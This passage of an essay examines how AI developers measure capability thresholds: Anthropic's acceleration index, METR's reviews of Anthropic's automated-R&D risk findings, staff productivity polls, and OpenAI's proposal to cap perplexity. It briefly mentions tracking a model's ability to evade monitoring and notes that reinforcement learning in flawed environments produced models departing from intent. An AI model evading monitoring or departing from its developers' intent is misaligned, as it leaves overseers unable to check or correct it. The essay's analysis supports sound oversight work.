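Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were announced only two months apart. If the steeper line is based on those two models alone, announcing Mythos Preview a month later with the same score would have cut the ratio from 4.3 to about 2.9. In that case, the ratio depends too much on launch dates to be a good basis for a safety decision.

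A steadier calculation compares a new model with the earlier trend. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month. But Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. A weaker successor therefore can't lower the ratio after a strong model has raised it.

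A single index can also miss a gain that matters for safety. Mowshowitz describes an internal Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of progress by his estimate. On a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. He suspects Anthropic had not given it the general skills that raise an index score.

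### METR's reviews of the evidence

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining the acceleration in its models' improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

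METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. The guess matters because the acceleration due to AI is the part most likely to compound.

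The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. On this view, the doubling is weak evidence of AI doing research, and there is less reason to expect another doubling.

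METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely.

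Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance".

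By the summer the margin had narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Eight times the code, four times the output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* opens by claiming that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Later, it says the eightfold increase is relative to 2024. The two claims can't both be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the 2021 to 2025 average must be higher than the 2024 level.

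Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 40% of the engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the same work takes 60% + 5% = 65% of the original time, so the engineer gets about 1.5 times as much done.

A second multiplier comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR has good reason to distrust such estimates, because experienced programmers in its early 2025 trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people have not necessarily got better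 at judging their effect.

"Four times as much" is also hard to interpret when AI changes the work people choose to do. A reader commenting on an article by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objected to measures such as the share of work done by AI for this reason. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of progress overstates their value. The poll partly avoided this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

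The largest disagreement is over how much higher staff output speeds up AI progress, which also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold gain in output would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain of around 40-fold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of output, Greenblatt's figures imply that a 5.6-fold gain would double it, while Anthropic's imply that a fourfold gain speeds progress up by only 30%. The same poll result can therefore be close to the threshold or far below it, depending on which estimate is right. More precise polling would not help until someone measures how much research depends on labour and how much on computing power.

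### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on AI's abilities, with safeguards required before each step up.

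Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text of N tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

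Suppose perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.90. That is a fall of 5%, and the loss falls by 7.4%, from 0.693 to 0.642. But a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 1,000-token text becomes more probable by a factor of

(2.00/1.90)^1000 = e^51.3

which is about 20 billion trillion. A writer could accurately describe the improvement as 5% or as a number with 23 digits. Neither shows how much more the model can do.

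OpenAI's actual figures are in this range. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities follow from them if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

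*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes almost three years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one. The data also bear on nostalgebraist's argument that each company sped up only once. OpenAI's second acceleration was in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, so late adoption of reasoning methods can't explain it.

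Unlike a benchmark score, loss doesn't reach a ceiling when a model answers every question correctly, and it continues to show small improvements. But it is hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, assigning the same probability to the whole text, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a loss of 0.80 per token, the second has a loss of 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

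The test text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on a small dataset from its own codebase, which other companies can't use unless OpenAI shares it. Ord worries that the sudden change of slope is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because confidence can also lower perplexity. Suppose two models each answer ten questions with two options. One gives the right option a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right with a perplexity of 1.96. The other gives the right option 99% on eight questions and 49% on two, so it gets only eight right but has a lower perplexity of 1.16.

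### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He then gave three objections to using loss as a limit.

Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. At 13.6 points a year, that 15.5-point gap is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable.

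Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

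Researchers can partly measure how much a cap on loss would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (interval 35% to 75%). If that held under a cap, two years of progress would take almost four. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, and warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. Companies barred from improving pretraining would also put more effort into everything else. A cap on loss therefore looks useful alongside other limits but weak on its own.

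Kaplan proposes tracking three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This covers the gap in OpenAI's measure but has the same difficulties as indexes and acceleration estimates.

Both companies have reasons to be careful about publishing such numbers as well as about acting on them. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival that learns which methods work may indeed advance faster, but when a company withholds the numbers, nobody outside can check whether it has crossed a threshold it set for itself.

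### What makes a threshold checkable

A threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a number. The table applies two possible rules to results from this section. The uplift range uses the standard deviation assumed earlier, the zero count assumes 56 trials, and the 1% limit is invented.

| Threshold | Estimate | 95% range | Crossed, by best estimate? | Crossed, by upper end of range? |
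|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress twice as fast | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
| Uplift of 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 to 3.8 | No | Yes |
| Unauthorized targets in 1% of trials | 0% | 0% to 5% | No | Yes |

The rule determines the outcome in all three cases. Using the upper end of the range is more cautious and gives developers a reason to run larger tests, because more data would narrow the range. It also means restricting some models that are below the limit, which hurts people who would have used them for medicine or for defending computer systems. A developer can reasonably choose either rule, but it has to choose before seeing the result.

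The threshold must also specify what the number is compared with. An uplift threshold should specify the control group's training, time and tools. It also needs a minimum score for the people who have the model, so that a strong control group can't hide a dangerous level of help. An acceleration threshold should specify the earlier period, the breakpoint and which models count. A perplexity threshold should specify the test text, the unit (per token or per character) and the stage of training. An outside body should hold the text so that no company can train on it.

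Finally, the policy should state who does the measuring and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic had reworded its thresholds by August 2026. He argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing doesn't count. He accepts that new evidence can justify a looser rule. A company could remain free to loosen its rules and still be held to them if it published every change beside the old wording and applied the change only to models it had not yet tested.
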